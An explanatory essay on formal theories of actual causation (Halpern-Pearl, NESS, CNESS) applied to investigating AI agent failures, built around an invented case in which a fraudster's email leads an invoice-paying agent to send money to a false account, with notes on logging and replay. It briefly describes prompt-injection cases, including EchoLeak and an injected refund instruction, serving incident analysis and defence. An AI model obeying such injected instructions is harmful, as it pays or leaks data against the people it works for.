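# What Records Are Needed to Establish the Actual Cause of a Multi-Step AI Agent Failure

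## What is an agent run, and what does it mean to ask for its actual cause?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task by acting on the world outside it, such as by searching files, sending messages, editing databases or paying bills. An agent run is one execution of a task, from the first instruction to the final outcome. When a long run ends in harm, investigators have to work out which of the many events in the run caused it. Philosophers call this a question of actual causation. They and computer scientists have built a formal theory of it, largely around examples such as rock-throwing and forest fires. Investigators can use this theory to work out what they must know before they can identify a cause, and therefore what must be recorded during the run.

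### The parts of a run

The model only receives and produces text. Ordinary software around it carries out actions such as sending a payment. Engineers call this software the scaffold or, as in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), the harness. The scaffold assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any material that has arrived since. A tool call is structured text that names a function and its arguments. When the model's output contains one, the scaffold parses it, runs the function and puts the result into the model's next input. A step is one such round, consisting of a model decision, the tool call or message it produces, and the result that comes back.

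Scaffolds fail too, and their failures can look like the model's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that leaves a bug in place because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal.

Developers can place controls between a tool call and its effect. Some are policies, which are written rules or automated checks on what the agent may do. Others require an approver, a person who must consent before an action takes effect. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes how a run pauses for approval. The software records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns the pending request with a saved state. Once someone has approved or rejected the request, the same run continues from that state. The guide also warns that, in OpenAI's toolkit, an input check runs only for the first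 agent in a chain, and a tool check runs only on the functions to which a developer has attached it. Investigators therefore can't conclude that a check ran on the harmful call just because the company had one.

The last element is the outcome, which Anthropic defines as the final state of the environment. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a payment, the evidence of the outcome is in the bank's ledger.

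### General and actual causation

Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent will read, so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction. "Prompt injection causes data leaks" is a general causal claim, while "this email caused this leak" is a claim of actual causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives drowsy driving causing crashes as an example of the first kind, and a particular drought causing a particular famine as an example of the second.

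The two kinds of claim need different evidence. Researchers can test a general claim by exposing many agents to many malicious emails and counting the leaks. That count can't establish what caused a particular leak, because a malicious email may have been in the inbox while the leak came from somewhere else. A particular case can even run against the general tendency. For example, company warnings that quote a fraudster's account number generally prevent fraud, but one would cause a loss if an agent copied the number from it and paid that account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis thought that people often misjudge cases with this structure because they confuse what generally helps to bring about an effect with what caused it in the particular case.

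General knowledge of how a system can fail may not be enough to establish the actual cause of a failure. In the EchoLeak vulnerability, an email with hidden instructions could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could list candidate factors from the public advisories. The scaffold had not filtered the malicious input or the harmful output, and an attacker had put the request in an inbox Copilot could read. The model had either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To determine which of these the model had done, Ezell and colleagues wanted logs of the email and the intermediate inputs, the model's reasoning traces and the change history of Copilot's defences. *Causal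 Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) similarly distinguishes an architecture diagram, which describes how components feed into each other in general, from a record of how they related on a particular occasion.

The most widely used test of actual causation is the but-for test. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, describes the test as changing one thing at a time and seeing if the outcome changes. On the standard reading of such counterfactuals, everything before the change stays as it was, and only later events may differ. For example, if we ask what would have happened had an agent not requested a payment, we keep the email it had already read the same, rather than infer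 that the email must have been honest.

Research on agents uses a version of the but-for test. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding and repairing agent failures, a language model proposes several replacements for one step of a failed run, and the system re-executes everything after that step for each replacement. The step counts as responsible if at least one replacement turns failure into success. The but-for test misses some causes, notably in preemption, where one cause brings about the outcome and stops a backup that would have done the same. The example below has no backup, but the test has a different difficulty there.

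### The payment case

To apply the test to a run with many parts, we need to state what depends on what. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a format for this, the structural causal model. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) introduces it informally. Each variable that the model explains has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. Halpern compares the equals sign to assignment in a programming language, because the right-hand side determines the left and not the other way around. The remaining variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model. A context is a complete setting of the exogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the context determines all the other values, and we can compute them in order.

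An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing that variable's equation with the value and leaving every other equation unchanged. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses interventions to define the but-for test exactly. In a model M and a context u, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both actually occur and there is some other value x′ for which setting X to x′ by intervention would prevent the outcome.

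Now take an invented case. A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. A fraudster, posing as a supplier, sends an email with "updated" bank details. The agent reads the invoice and the email and requests a payment to the account in the email. An automated check would normally compare that account with a list of approved accounts, but someone has switched the list off, so the request goes through. An employee whose consent the payment needs looks at the request and approves it. The payment tool transfers the money, which the company never recovers. Six variables describe this, each with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

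- E: the email carries false bank details.
- A: the agent requests payment to that account.
- P: the policy check lets the request through.
- H: the approver consents.
- S: the payment executes.
- L: the money is lost.

The equations are A = E, S = (A and P and H), and L = S. The context sets E, P and H to 1 in this run, so A, S and L are also 1. Each row after the first in the table below shows one intervention and the recomputed values of the other variables.

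| Intervention | E | A | P | H | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest email: E set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No request: A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Check blocks: P set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approver refuses: H set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment fails: S set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each intervention prevents the loss, so the email, the agent's request, the open check, the approval and the execution of the payment are all but-for causes of it. The but-for test does not rank them. The model has no variable for the person who switched the list off, because that fact is part of the context that determines P. If we added a variable for it, it would become a sixth but-for cause. Without that variable, no analysis of the model can identify it as a cause, just as, in Halpern's example, a model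 without a variable for smoking cannot yield the conclusion that smoking caused someone's cancer. All verdicts of this kind are relative to a model. Halpern considers this an advantage because it moves the argument to which model better describes the world. It also means that investigators need to justify their choice of variables.

The law has long recognized that a harm can have many but-for causes. The Ninth Circuit's instruction gives the example of a car accident in which the defendant ran a red light and the plaintiff failed to signal a turn. Each failure is a but-for cause, because such a cause need not be the sole cause or even a primary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that Anglo-American courts therefore treat the but-for test, or "cause in fact", as only the first of two requirements. The second, "proximate cause", excludes connections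 that are too remote, freakish or coincidental. Scholars dispute whether it concerns causation at all or is a matter of political policy. Having several causes also doesn't necessarily reduce liability, since the law commonly holds two wrongdoers each fully liable when both of their acts were necessary for the harm.

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of causal selection. Suppose someone's flowers die during a holiday because the gardener did not water them. The Queen did not water them either, and they would have lived if she had, yet few people would call her omission a cause. Some philosophers conclude that a cause must also depart from what is normal or expected. Lewis held that both omissions are causes and that the Queen's is merely not worth mentioning. In the payment case, if only departures from the normal are causes, the forged email and the disabled list still count,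 but a routine approval, one of perhaps hundreds that week, might not. But the investigator would then need to know what was normal, for instance how often the list was off and how often the approver refused anything, and the record of a single run does not contain that.

Agent developers also select among causes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads an injected instruction, decides to grant a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that issued the refund, because that call was the mechanical consequence of a decision one step earlier. This is sensible advice on what to repair, but it does not follow from the but-for test, under which the issuing step qualifies as fully as S does in the payment case. Distinguishing the candidate causes requires further facts about how each component would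 have behaved under other conditions, what rules applied to it and, where blame is at issue, what the people involved knew.

### What each part of the model requires of the records

To build the payment model for a real loss, investigators would need three sorts of material, one for each formal ingredient.

| Formal item | In the payment case | Records that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the variables | E, A, P, H, S and L all equal 1 | The email as the agent received it, the tool call with its arguments, the check's result, the approver's decision and the bank's ledger entry, in order |
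| Equations | A = E; S = A and P and H; L = S | The exact model version, system prompt, scaffold code and tool versions, and the check's rules and settings at that hour |
| Context | Whatever made E, P and H equal 1, and the chance element in the agent's choice | Outside inputs, the state of any data the tools read and when they read it, and the random draws |

The values come from event records. Ezell and colleagues ask for the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and parsers in the scaffold, with timestamps and identifiers. Mahale adds that each step should record the identifier of the step whose output it used, because investigators who can't recover the order of events can't tell which ones to hold fixed while changing another.

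Investigators need more evidence to establish the equations, because equations also cover values that did not occur. For example, A = E implies that the agent would not have requested this payment if the email had been honest, which it was not. To support that claim, investigators need the component itself or enough detail to rebuild it. "Model version" describes that detail only loosely. Mahale's specification, which lists twelve requirements for records that would permit causal attribution, includes the numerical precision at which the model ran, the versions of the software that served it and the type of processor, since changing any of these may change the output. No company has yet tried to meet the specification, so its costs are estimates. The records must also include settings such as the disabled list, whether the investigator puts them in an equation or in the context.

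The random draws are the least obvious entry. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same agent with the same email might on another attempt have queried the new account number instead of paying it. The equation A = E is therefore shorthand, since it leaves out the draw. In Shah's model of a run, the model draws an action at random at each step, with probabilities that depend on everything in its input. One could attach those probabilities to the equations and say that a cause is whatever made the outcome much more likely, which is roughly how Lewis handled chance. Halpern prefers to keep the equations deterministic and put all the randomness in the exogenous variables. The draw is then part of the context, like the email, and an investigator who wants to replay the run from some step with one thing changed has to hold the draw fixed along with the rest. Mahale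 proposes that developers generate each draw from a recorded key that depends only on the run, the step and the number of the repetition. Mahale estimates that this takes no extra effort if developers build it in when they design the system, but nobody can add it after the run is over.

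## Why are records of actions and outcomes not enough?

The payment case so far has a single route from the forged email to the loss, but real companies build in backup routes. For example, a scaffold retries a failed call, another agent processes the same invoices, or a refused request goes to a different approver. With a backup, the but-for test can fail to find any cause of a harm even when investigators have a record of every action and the outcome, so they also need to know how far each route got.

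### The two rock-throwers

In the standard example, which Halpern takes from the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw fails the but-for test, and so does Billy's, though nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle.

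A first attempt at a causal model might have one variable for each throw (ST and BT) and one for the bottle shattering (BS), with the equation BS = ST or BT. Nothing in this model distinguishes the two children. The same equation describes a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which would have been enough. Philosophers call the fire a case of overdetermination, because both causes operate, and the bottle a case of preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats both as basic patterns that a method of causal analysis should handle.

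We call Suzy's throw the cause because her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. Halpern and Pearl represent this by adding two variables to the model, SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". The equations become SH = ST, BH = (BT and not SH), and BS = (SH or BH). In what actually happened, SH was 1 and BH was 0.

### Halpern's modified definition

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The version that Halpern proposed in 2015, usually called the modified definition, is simpler than either. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, in a causal model M and a context u. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

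- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, whose actual values are w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that φ does not happen if we set X to x′ while holding W at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires only that the suspected cause and the outcome both occurred. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The main condition, AC2, is the but-for test with one addition. When we change the suspected cause to another value x′, we may hold any other variables W fixed, but only at their actual values w. Halpern calls a choice of W, w and x′ that passes the test a witness.

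Suzy's throw satisfies AC2 because the bottle survives if we remove her throw and hold BH (whether Billy's rock hits) at its actual value of 0. Billy's throw fails because Suzy's rock still hits without it, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't prevent that. In the forest fire, neither the lightning nor the match satisfies AC2 alone, because the forest still burns if we remove one and hold the other at its actual value. Only the two together satisfy AC2, so Halpern calls their conjunction the cause and each of them part of a cause.

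If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. So every but-for cause is also an actual cause, including the five in the original payment case.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) grants that freezing variables seems ad hoc at first, but defends it by pointing to another use. Suppose that a lender may legitimately consider an applicant's salary, but not an impression of how reliable the applicant seems. We can isolate the effect of one path by freezing everything off that path at its actual value and seeing what difference remains. Freezing BH does the same for Suzy, because it separates her throw's effect on the bottle from its effect on Billy's chance of hitting it. Halpern does not claim to have proved that the definition is right, and doubts that anybody could. He argues for it on the grounds that it does well on the known hard cases.

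### A second agent requests the same payment

Suppose that besides the original agent (the "invoice agent"), the company runs a "batch agent" that pays overdue invoices in batches. The fraudster has sent the false bank details to a mailbox that the batch agent reads. The batch agent requests the same payment through a route that the finance department approved in advance, so the request bypasses both the account check and the approver. The bank has already made the invoice agent's payment when this request arrives, so it rejects the request as a duplicate.

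The model needs two more variables. B is 1 if the batch agent requests the payment, and S_B is 1 if the batch agent's payment executes. The context sets B to 1. The equations A = E and S = (A and P and H) stay as they were, and there are two new ones:

- S_B = B and not S
- L = S or S_B

If the invoice agent had not requested the payment, the bank would have found no duplicate and would have executed the batch agent's request. The money is lost either way. The same goes for the email, the open check, the approval and the execution of the first payment. None of the five is a but-for cause any longer, and neither is B, so this loss has no but-for cause at all. (If both agents had taken the account number from one email, that email would still be a but-for cause, so investigators need to know where the batch agent got the number.)

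The modified definition finds causes by freezing S_B at 0, the value it actually had.

| Change | A | B | S | S_B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0, S_B held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B set to 0, S_B held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows that A is an actual cause, and the same witness works for E, P, H and S. No such row exists for B, because as long as the invoice agent's payment goes through, the money is lost whatever the batch agent does. B isn't part of a larger cause either. Changing A and B together would prevent the loss, but A satisfies AC2 without B, so AC3 excludes the pair.

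Now suppose that the company's logs contain both agents' requests, the check, the approval and the loss, but not what the bank did with each request. Investigators then have to leave S and S_B out of the model, and substituting the equations into each other gives L = (A and P and H) or B. As in the forest fire example, setting A to 0 no longer prevents the loss, whichever other variables are frozen at their actual values. A is now only part of a cause, together with B. The minimal causes in this model are E with B, A with B, P with B, and H with B, so the batch agent's request is part of every cause, even though its payment never left the bank. When the logs included the bank's rejection of that payment, the request was not part of any cause.

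Investigators need the record of the failed payment, S_B, to reach the original verdict. If they lose S, they can still freeze S_B at 0 and reach it, but keeping S does not make up for losing S_B. They might infer the missing value, for instance from a ledger entry that names the request it settled, together with the bank's rule on duplicates. This assumes that the rule worked that day, which the rejection message would have shown directly.

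The order in which the requests reached the bank also matters. The equation S_B = (B and not S) assumes that the invoice agent's payment arrived first. Halpern points out that the context can determine the order instead, so a model need not assume it. Investigators therefore need a timestamp from the bank. If the batch agent's request had arrived first, the two agents would have swapped roles, and timestamps from the agents' own scaffolds might not have revealed it.

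The company should fix the batch agent whether or not it was a cause of the loss, because it was ready to pay a fraudster. The question of cause matters when someone has to be held responsible for the loss, for example if different suppliers built the two agents.

Current tools for analysing agent failures don't handle this case. *CausalFlow* cites Halpern and Pearl as its inspiration, but its reruns don't hold any later event at its actual value. If the invoice agent's request were replaced, the batch agent's payment would go through in the rerun. The request would therefore score 0, unless one of the proposed replacements also happened to stop the batch agent.

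### Which variables to include

The verdict changed because the model left out variables. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives a minimum requirement for cases of preemption, which is that the model must contain a variable whose value differs according to which candidate was the actual cause. BH is such a variable for the bottle, and S_B is one for the payment. The two requests don't meet the requirement, because both agents requested the payment regardless of which request the bank executed.

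Beyond that minimum, much extra detail does not change the verdict. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests that new variables affect the verdict only if they change the shape of the causal graph. The simple model of the bottle has one path from each throw to the shattering. Adding variables for the two hits creates a third path, from Suzy's throw through her hit to Billy's miss. In the payment case, the corresponding path runs from A through S to S_B and represents the first payment blocking the second. If twenty servers passed the invoice agent's request on to the bank, adding a variable for each would only lengthen an existing path. On this view, investigators should look for the points where one process can interfere with another. The paper offers its claim about the graph's shape as an intuition and leaves the exact mathematical conditions open.

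Some added variables do harm. Suppose that both requests reach the bank in the same file, and the bank merges identical entries into one transfer. Neither request blocked the other, so this is real overdetermination, and A and B should get the same verdict. But an investigator could define a variable D for "the batch agent's request was there alone", with D = (B and not A), and write L = A or D, leaving out the check and the approval for simplicity. Freezing D at 0 then makes A a cause, while B is not even part of one. An investigator who defined the mirror-image variable would clear the invoice agent instead. Halpern constructs the same situation with the forest fire and regards it as a feature, since the variables we choose reflect what we care about. That is reasonable for a theorist, but less so for an inquiry in which each supplier would like to choose the variables. D and S_B have the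 same equations, so they can't be distinguished mathematically, but S_B describes something the bank did, whereas D is a description the investigator made up. A variable that decides between two suspects should correspond to an event that some system logged before there was a dispute.

Even variables for real events can lead to wrong conclusions about causes. In an example of Hall's, an engineer flips a railway switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin later, and the train arrives anyway. The flip is not a cause of the arrival if one variable records which track the train took, but it is a cause if each track has its own variable. In that case, we can hold "the train went on the left track" at 0 and undo the flip, which leaves the train on neither track. Many scaffolds contain similar switches, such as a load balancer that sends each call to one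 of two identical servers. If the log has a line for each server, the modified definition makes the load balancer's choice a cause of the stolen payment. Halpern removes such causes by ranking how normal the imagined situations are.

If we take as given that the batch agent made its request, the equations for the payment case have the same form as those for the switch. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) raises this problem for Andreas and Günther, who have proposed seven accounts of causation between them. If structure alone separates a switch from a case of preemption, their later accounts give verdicts on several variants of the switch that they themselves would call wrong. If the distinction depends on the backup being deviant (out of the ordinary), those accounts fail on preemption with an ordinary backup. Automatic retries and batch runs are very ordinary backups,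 so investigators of agent failures should expect to meet the second problem often.

Investigators can't count on settling what caused a failure by adding variables to their model. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* holds that a verdict which stays the same as variables are added is a strong reason to accept the model. But *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) shows that the verdict may never settle. It constructs an artificial, endless series of models, each of which extends the last without contradicting it, and in which the same event is alternately a cause and not a cause.

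In the worst case, the search through possible sets W also quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty other variables give about a million possible sets, and Halpern proved that testing whether even a single event is a cause is NP-complete. *A Computationally Feasible Framework* requires the analyst to list in advance the suspects, which may turn out to be causes, and the witnesses, which the analyst may freeze. An investigator could do the same, and the list of witnesses would also identify the intermediate events that must be recorded.

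The record should therefore show, for every route that could have led to the same outcome and every safeguard that could have prevented it, whether it started, how far it got, what ended it and when. This includes failed attempts, such as retries, timeouts, cancelled jobs and rejected duplicates. The same applies to approvals. If, in the original case without the batch agent, a manager signed whatever the approver refused, the approver's consent would not be a but-for cause of the loss, because the manager would have signed after a refusal. The consent becomes a cause when we hold fixed the fact that the manager never signed, and to do that we need a record that the request never went to the manager.

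Finer records can create spurious causes, as in the railway switch example, if investigators put every logged event into the model as a variable. They can avoid this by merging two recorded events into one variable later, as with the two tracks, but they can't split a variable if nobody recorded the difference. The greater obstacle is that much of this evidence lies outside the failed run. The batch agent's request belongs to another run, perhaps on another team's system, and the rejection is in the bank's records, so even perfect logs of the invoice agent's run would contain neither.

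### Do other definitions need the same records?

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) says that a universal mathematical definition of actual causation has yet to be found, and that some authors would rather use several definitions than keep looking for one. Halpern and Pearl's definitions remain the most influential. A logging rule that worked only for the 2015 version would have limited use, so the payment case is worth testing on other definitions too.

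The original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions let investigators set W to values it did not actually have, but require the suspected cause to still be enough for the outcome when other variables return to their actual values. To show that A is a cause, we can suppose that the batch agent made no request, so that the loss depends on A. The same argument fails for B. If we suppose that the invoice agent made no request, returning S_B to its actual value of 0 prevents the loss even though the batch agent has asked for the money. The verdicts on the full model are therefore the same as under the modified definition, and they depend on the same rejection message, which here rules out B. Without S and S_B, both requests become full causes. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones, so the older definitions may identify additional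 causes but cannot rule out any that the modified definition identifies.

Halpern and Pearl's original definition of actual cause sometimes counts strange things as causes. Suppose an administrator had given the batch agent permission to make payments, the batch agent never made a request, and the invoice agent's payment went through. The original definition counts the unused permission as a cause of the loss, because the permission would have mattered if the batch agent had acted and the invoice agent had not. Hopkins and Pearl gave an example with the same structure, in which one person loads a gun that nobody fires while someone else shoots the victim. This example led Halpern and Pearl to revise their definition in 2005.

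The older definitions also require records of options that were available but not taken. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause. Under the older ones, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 100 or nothing. For an AI agent, the corresponding records would be its spending limits and list of available tools, which are settings and so don't appear in a list of its actions.

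The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test for causation called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", from an idea of Hart and Honoré. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the outcome, and if the set would not have been sufficient without it. The test is meant to handle backups because a condition can be a cause even if other sufficient sets existed. But it can be unclear whether a set is sufficient. In an example of Wright's that Halpern discusses, Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. Drinking poisoned tea looks sufficient for death, which would make Paula's act a cause. Wright replies that Victoria also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern agrees that this fact is crucial, but argues that the test as Wright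 stated it gives no reason to include it. Either way, the investigator needs a record of an intermediate state to decide whether the poison was a cause, and the same is true of the batch agent's request.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) makes the test precise by treating each structural equation as a set of causal laws. A cause must connect to the outcome through an unbroken chain, where each link is a necessary element of a set sufficient for the next. In the payment case, such a chain runs from A through S to L. B has no such chain because the earlier payment was enough by itself to make the bank reject the request. Without S and S_B, both requests count as causes.

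An unbroken chain from an action to a harm is not enough to make the action a cause, as *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) shows with an example of two assassins. In the payments case, suppose the invoice agent had refused to pay and the batch agent's payment had gone through. The refusal left the invoice unpaid, which allowed the batch payment, which lost the money. Because this chain is unbroken, the refusal caused the loss by the NESS test. Beckers's counterfactual version, CNESS, also requires that some alternative action would not have led to the same outcome along the same path or part of it. Paying would have lost the money along part of that path, so under CNESS the refusal is not a cause. Investigators who use CNESS must be able to trace the path that led to the harm, and the path they would have to compare it with runs through the batch agent.

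CNESS and the modified definition disagree in some cases. One is the unused permission example, changed so that the invoice agent is a fallback that pays only when the batch agent does not. Under the modified definition, the permission and the batch agent's inaction are now a joint cause of the loss. Under CNESS, the permission is still not part of a cause, and Beckers finds it absurd that this change should make it part of one. I don't see how any log could settle this, since supporters of both definitions can accept every recorded fact, including the rule that made the invoice agent a fallback. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) argues that collecting intuitions about examples has failed to produce a consensus, and derives twelve further definitions from six notions of sufficiency and two of necessity.

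Other accounts start from the timing of actions. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) defines the primary cause as the action that made the outcome true, provided that no later action undid it. Earlier actions are indirect causes if they made that action possible. In the paper's example, a power plant's cooling system fails, is repaired and fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the final state. The first failure and the repair are indirect causes, because the system could not have failed again without being repaired. Similarly, if the bank had recalled the invoice agent's payment and then let the batch agent's through, the recall would be an indirect cause. The record must therefore continue past the first loss and include reversals. Khan and colleagues check this definition with an adapted but-for test, which deletes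 the cause from the history along with the actions it preempted, and an analyst can delete those actions only if the history includes them.

The definition in Fatemi and Gowda's *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) comes closer to reversing the verdict. It requires a cause to raise the minimum probability of the outcome, taken over everything anyone might still do, and that minimum must stay above its earlier level until the outcome occurs. Suppose the batch agent had queued its request in the morning and nobody could withdraw it. The loss would then have been certain, so the request would be a cause. The invoice agent's payment that afternoon would not be, because it could not raise the probability further. To apply this definition, investigators need to know when each request became irrevocable, which the other definitions do not require.

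*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the account of actual cause closest to agent systems. The processes in the title are a standard mathematical model of several agents that act over time with incomplete information. Each agent has an information state, which is everything its next decision depends on. The definition starts from a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information state at that step in the run with the changed actions. Otherwise, the action is only a circumstance under which the cause operates.

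In the payment case, one minimal set consists of the two requests. Neither agent knew of the other's request, so both requests are parts of a cause, even though the bank rejected one. The rejection message doesn't change this, because the analysis includes only agents' actions, and the bank's reply is not one. If the bank were treated as a third agent, A would also be a cause by itself, but the pair would remain a cause. This analysis differs from Halpern's on the central case, so an investigator would have to choose between them.

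The two accounts agree again if the batch agent first looks up the invoice and requests payment only if it is still open. It would have found this invoice paid and done nothing. If the invoice agent had not paid, the lookup would have shown an open invoice, so the batch agent's inaction is a circumstance and A is the cause. To establish that, investigators need to know what the lookup returned, but a log of only the tool calls that changed something would not include it.

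Triantafyllou and colleagues also object that the modified definition can count an agent's choice as a cause when the agent had no control over the outcome. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's water, and an assassin who is watching puts poison into the wine. With the assassin's choice held fixed, the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. To measure how often this kind of problem occurs, the researchers simulated a card game between two teams and analysed games that one team had failed to win. When that team's two agents made twelve moves between them, the modified definition treated at least two moves in most games as parts of causes, even though the agent would have had different information in the imagined game. The but-for test did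 this for at least three moves in most games. These players followed short fixed rules, and the researchers knew every rule and every random draw. For a language model, the information state is at least the whole input to that decision, so each agent's record has to contain its full input at every step, whether or not it went on to act.

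## Can the failed run be replayed to see what would have happened?

In the payment case, the equation A = E also applies to an honest email, which the agent never received. If investigators have the agent's full input, they can test the equation by restarting the run just before the decision with an honest email and seeing what the agent does. How much they learn depends on how accurately they can restore the earlier state and how they interpret differing results from repeated replays.

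### Restarting from a chosen step

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, restarts a run at a chosen step k as follows:

1. Restore everything the model read before its decision at step k: the system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and all earlier messages. The earlier steps stay as they happened.
2. Change one thing or, for comparison, nothing.
3. Let the agent continue to the end and make every later decision afresh.
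4. Score the outcome from 0 to 1 by a rule chosen in advance, such as whether the ledger shows a transfer to the fraudster's account.
5. Repeat this many times, and compare how often the harm occurs with and without the change.

Shah provides five kinds of change, which need different things from the record.

| Change at step k | In the payment case | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the decision | The agent decides again with the same false email | The complete input at that step, the model version and the sampling settings |
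| Replace the action | The agent queries the new bank details instead of paying | The same, plus tools that can respond to an action nobody took in the original run |
| Replace a tool's result | The mail tool returns an honest email | The result exactly as the scaffold passed it to the model, including any cuts |
| Edit the history | An earlier instruction disappears | Every earlier message, with a label for its source |
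| Swap the model | A newer version takes over from step k | Both versions, and a scaffold that works with each |

Resampling is the baseline because it changes only the chance element. If 98 of 100 resampled decisions lead to the loss, the agent was nearly certain to fail from that state, whereas if only five do, the original run was unlucky. But resampling an early step also redraws every later decision, so a step that played no part can appear to matter. Shah therefore needs another rule to select one step from the results.

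*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a diagnosis by correcting the suspected step and letting the agent continue. It pairs each correction with a placebo, a second try without the correction. Agents sometimes recover on a second try anyway, and without this baseline, investigators might credit the correction for that recovery.

Investigators also have to decide what "an honest email" means. They could delete the email, replace it with an unrelated one, or keep its wording and change only the account number. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that the altered history should differ from the real one only in what the explanation names. If the claim is that the false account number caused the payment, only the number should change. Even the label for a message's source can matter. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by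 Chen and colleagues, who gave models the same wrong claim either as their own earlier thought or as a message from elsewhere, such as a user or a tool. Labelling the claim as someone else's raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Changing an input in a replay does not undo the actions the agent has already taken. Suppose the agent saved the false account number in the supplier database before step k. A replay that replaces only the email then combines an honest message with a corrupted database, which could never have occurred together. To measure the email's whole effect, investigators have to restart before the agent read it or correct the database as well. Changes left over from earlier steps can have large effects. In ChainSWE, a test of coding agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the testers reset the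 code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from the code left by earlier work.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same text every time.

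In practice, a model given the same prompt at temperature 0 often does not produce the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different texts when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". In an agent run, the first token that differs could be the name of a tool.

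Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers for each request. The exact probabilities the model assigns to tokens can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference is enough to change which one is more likely.

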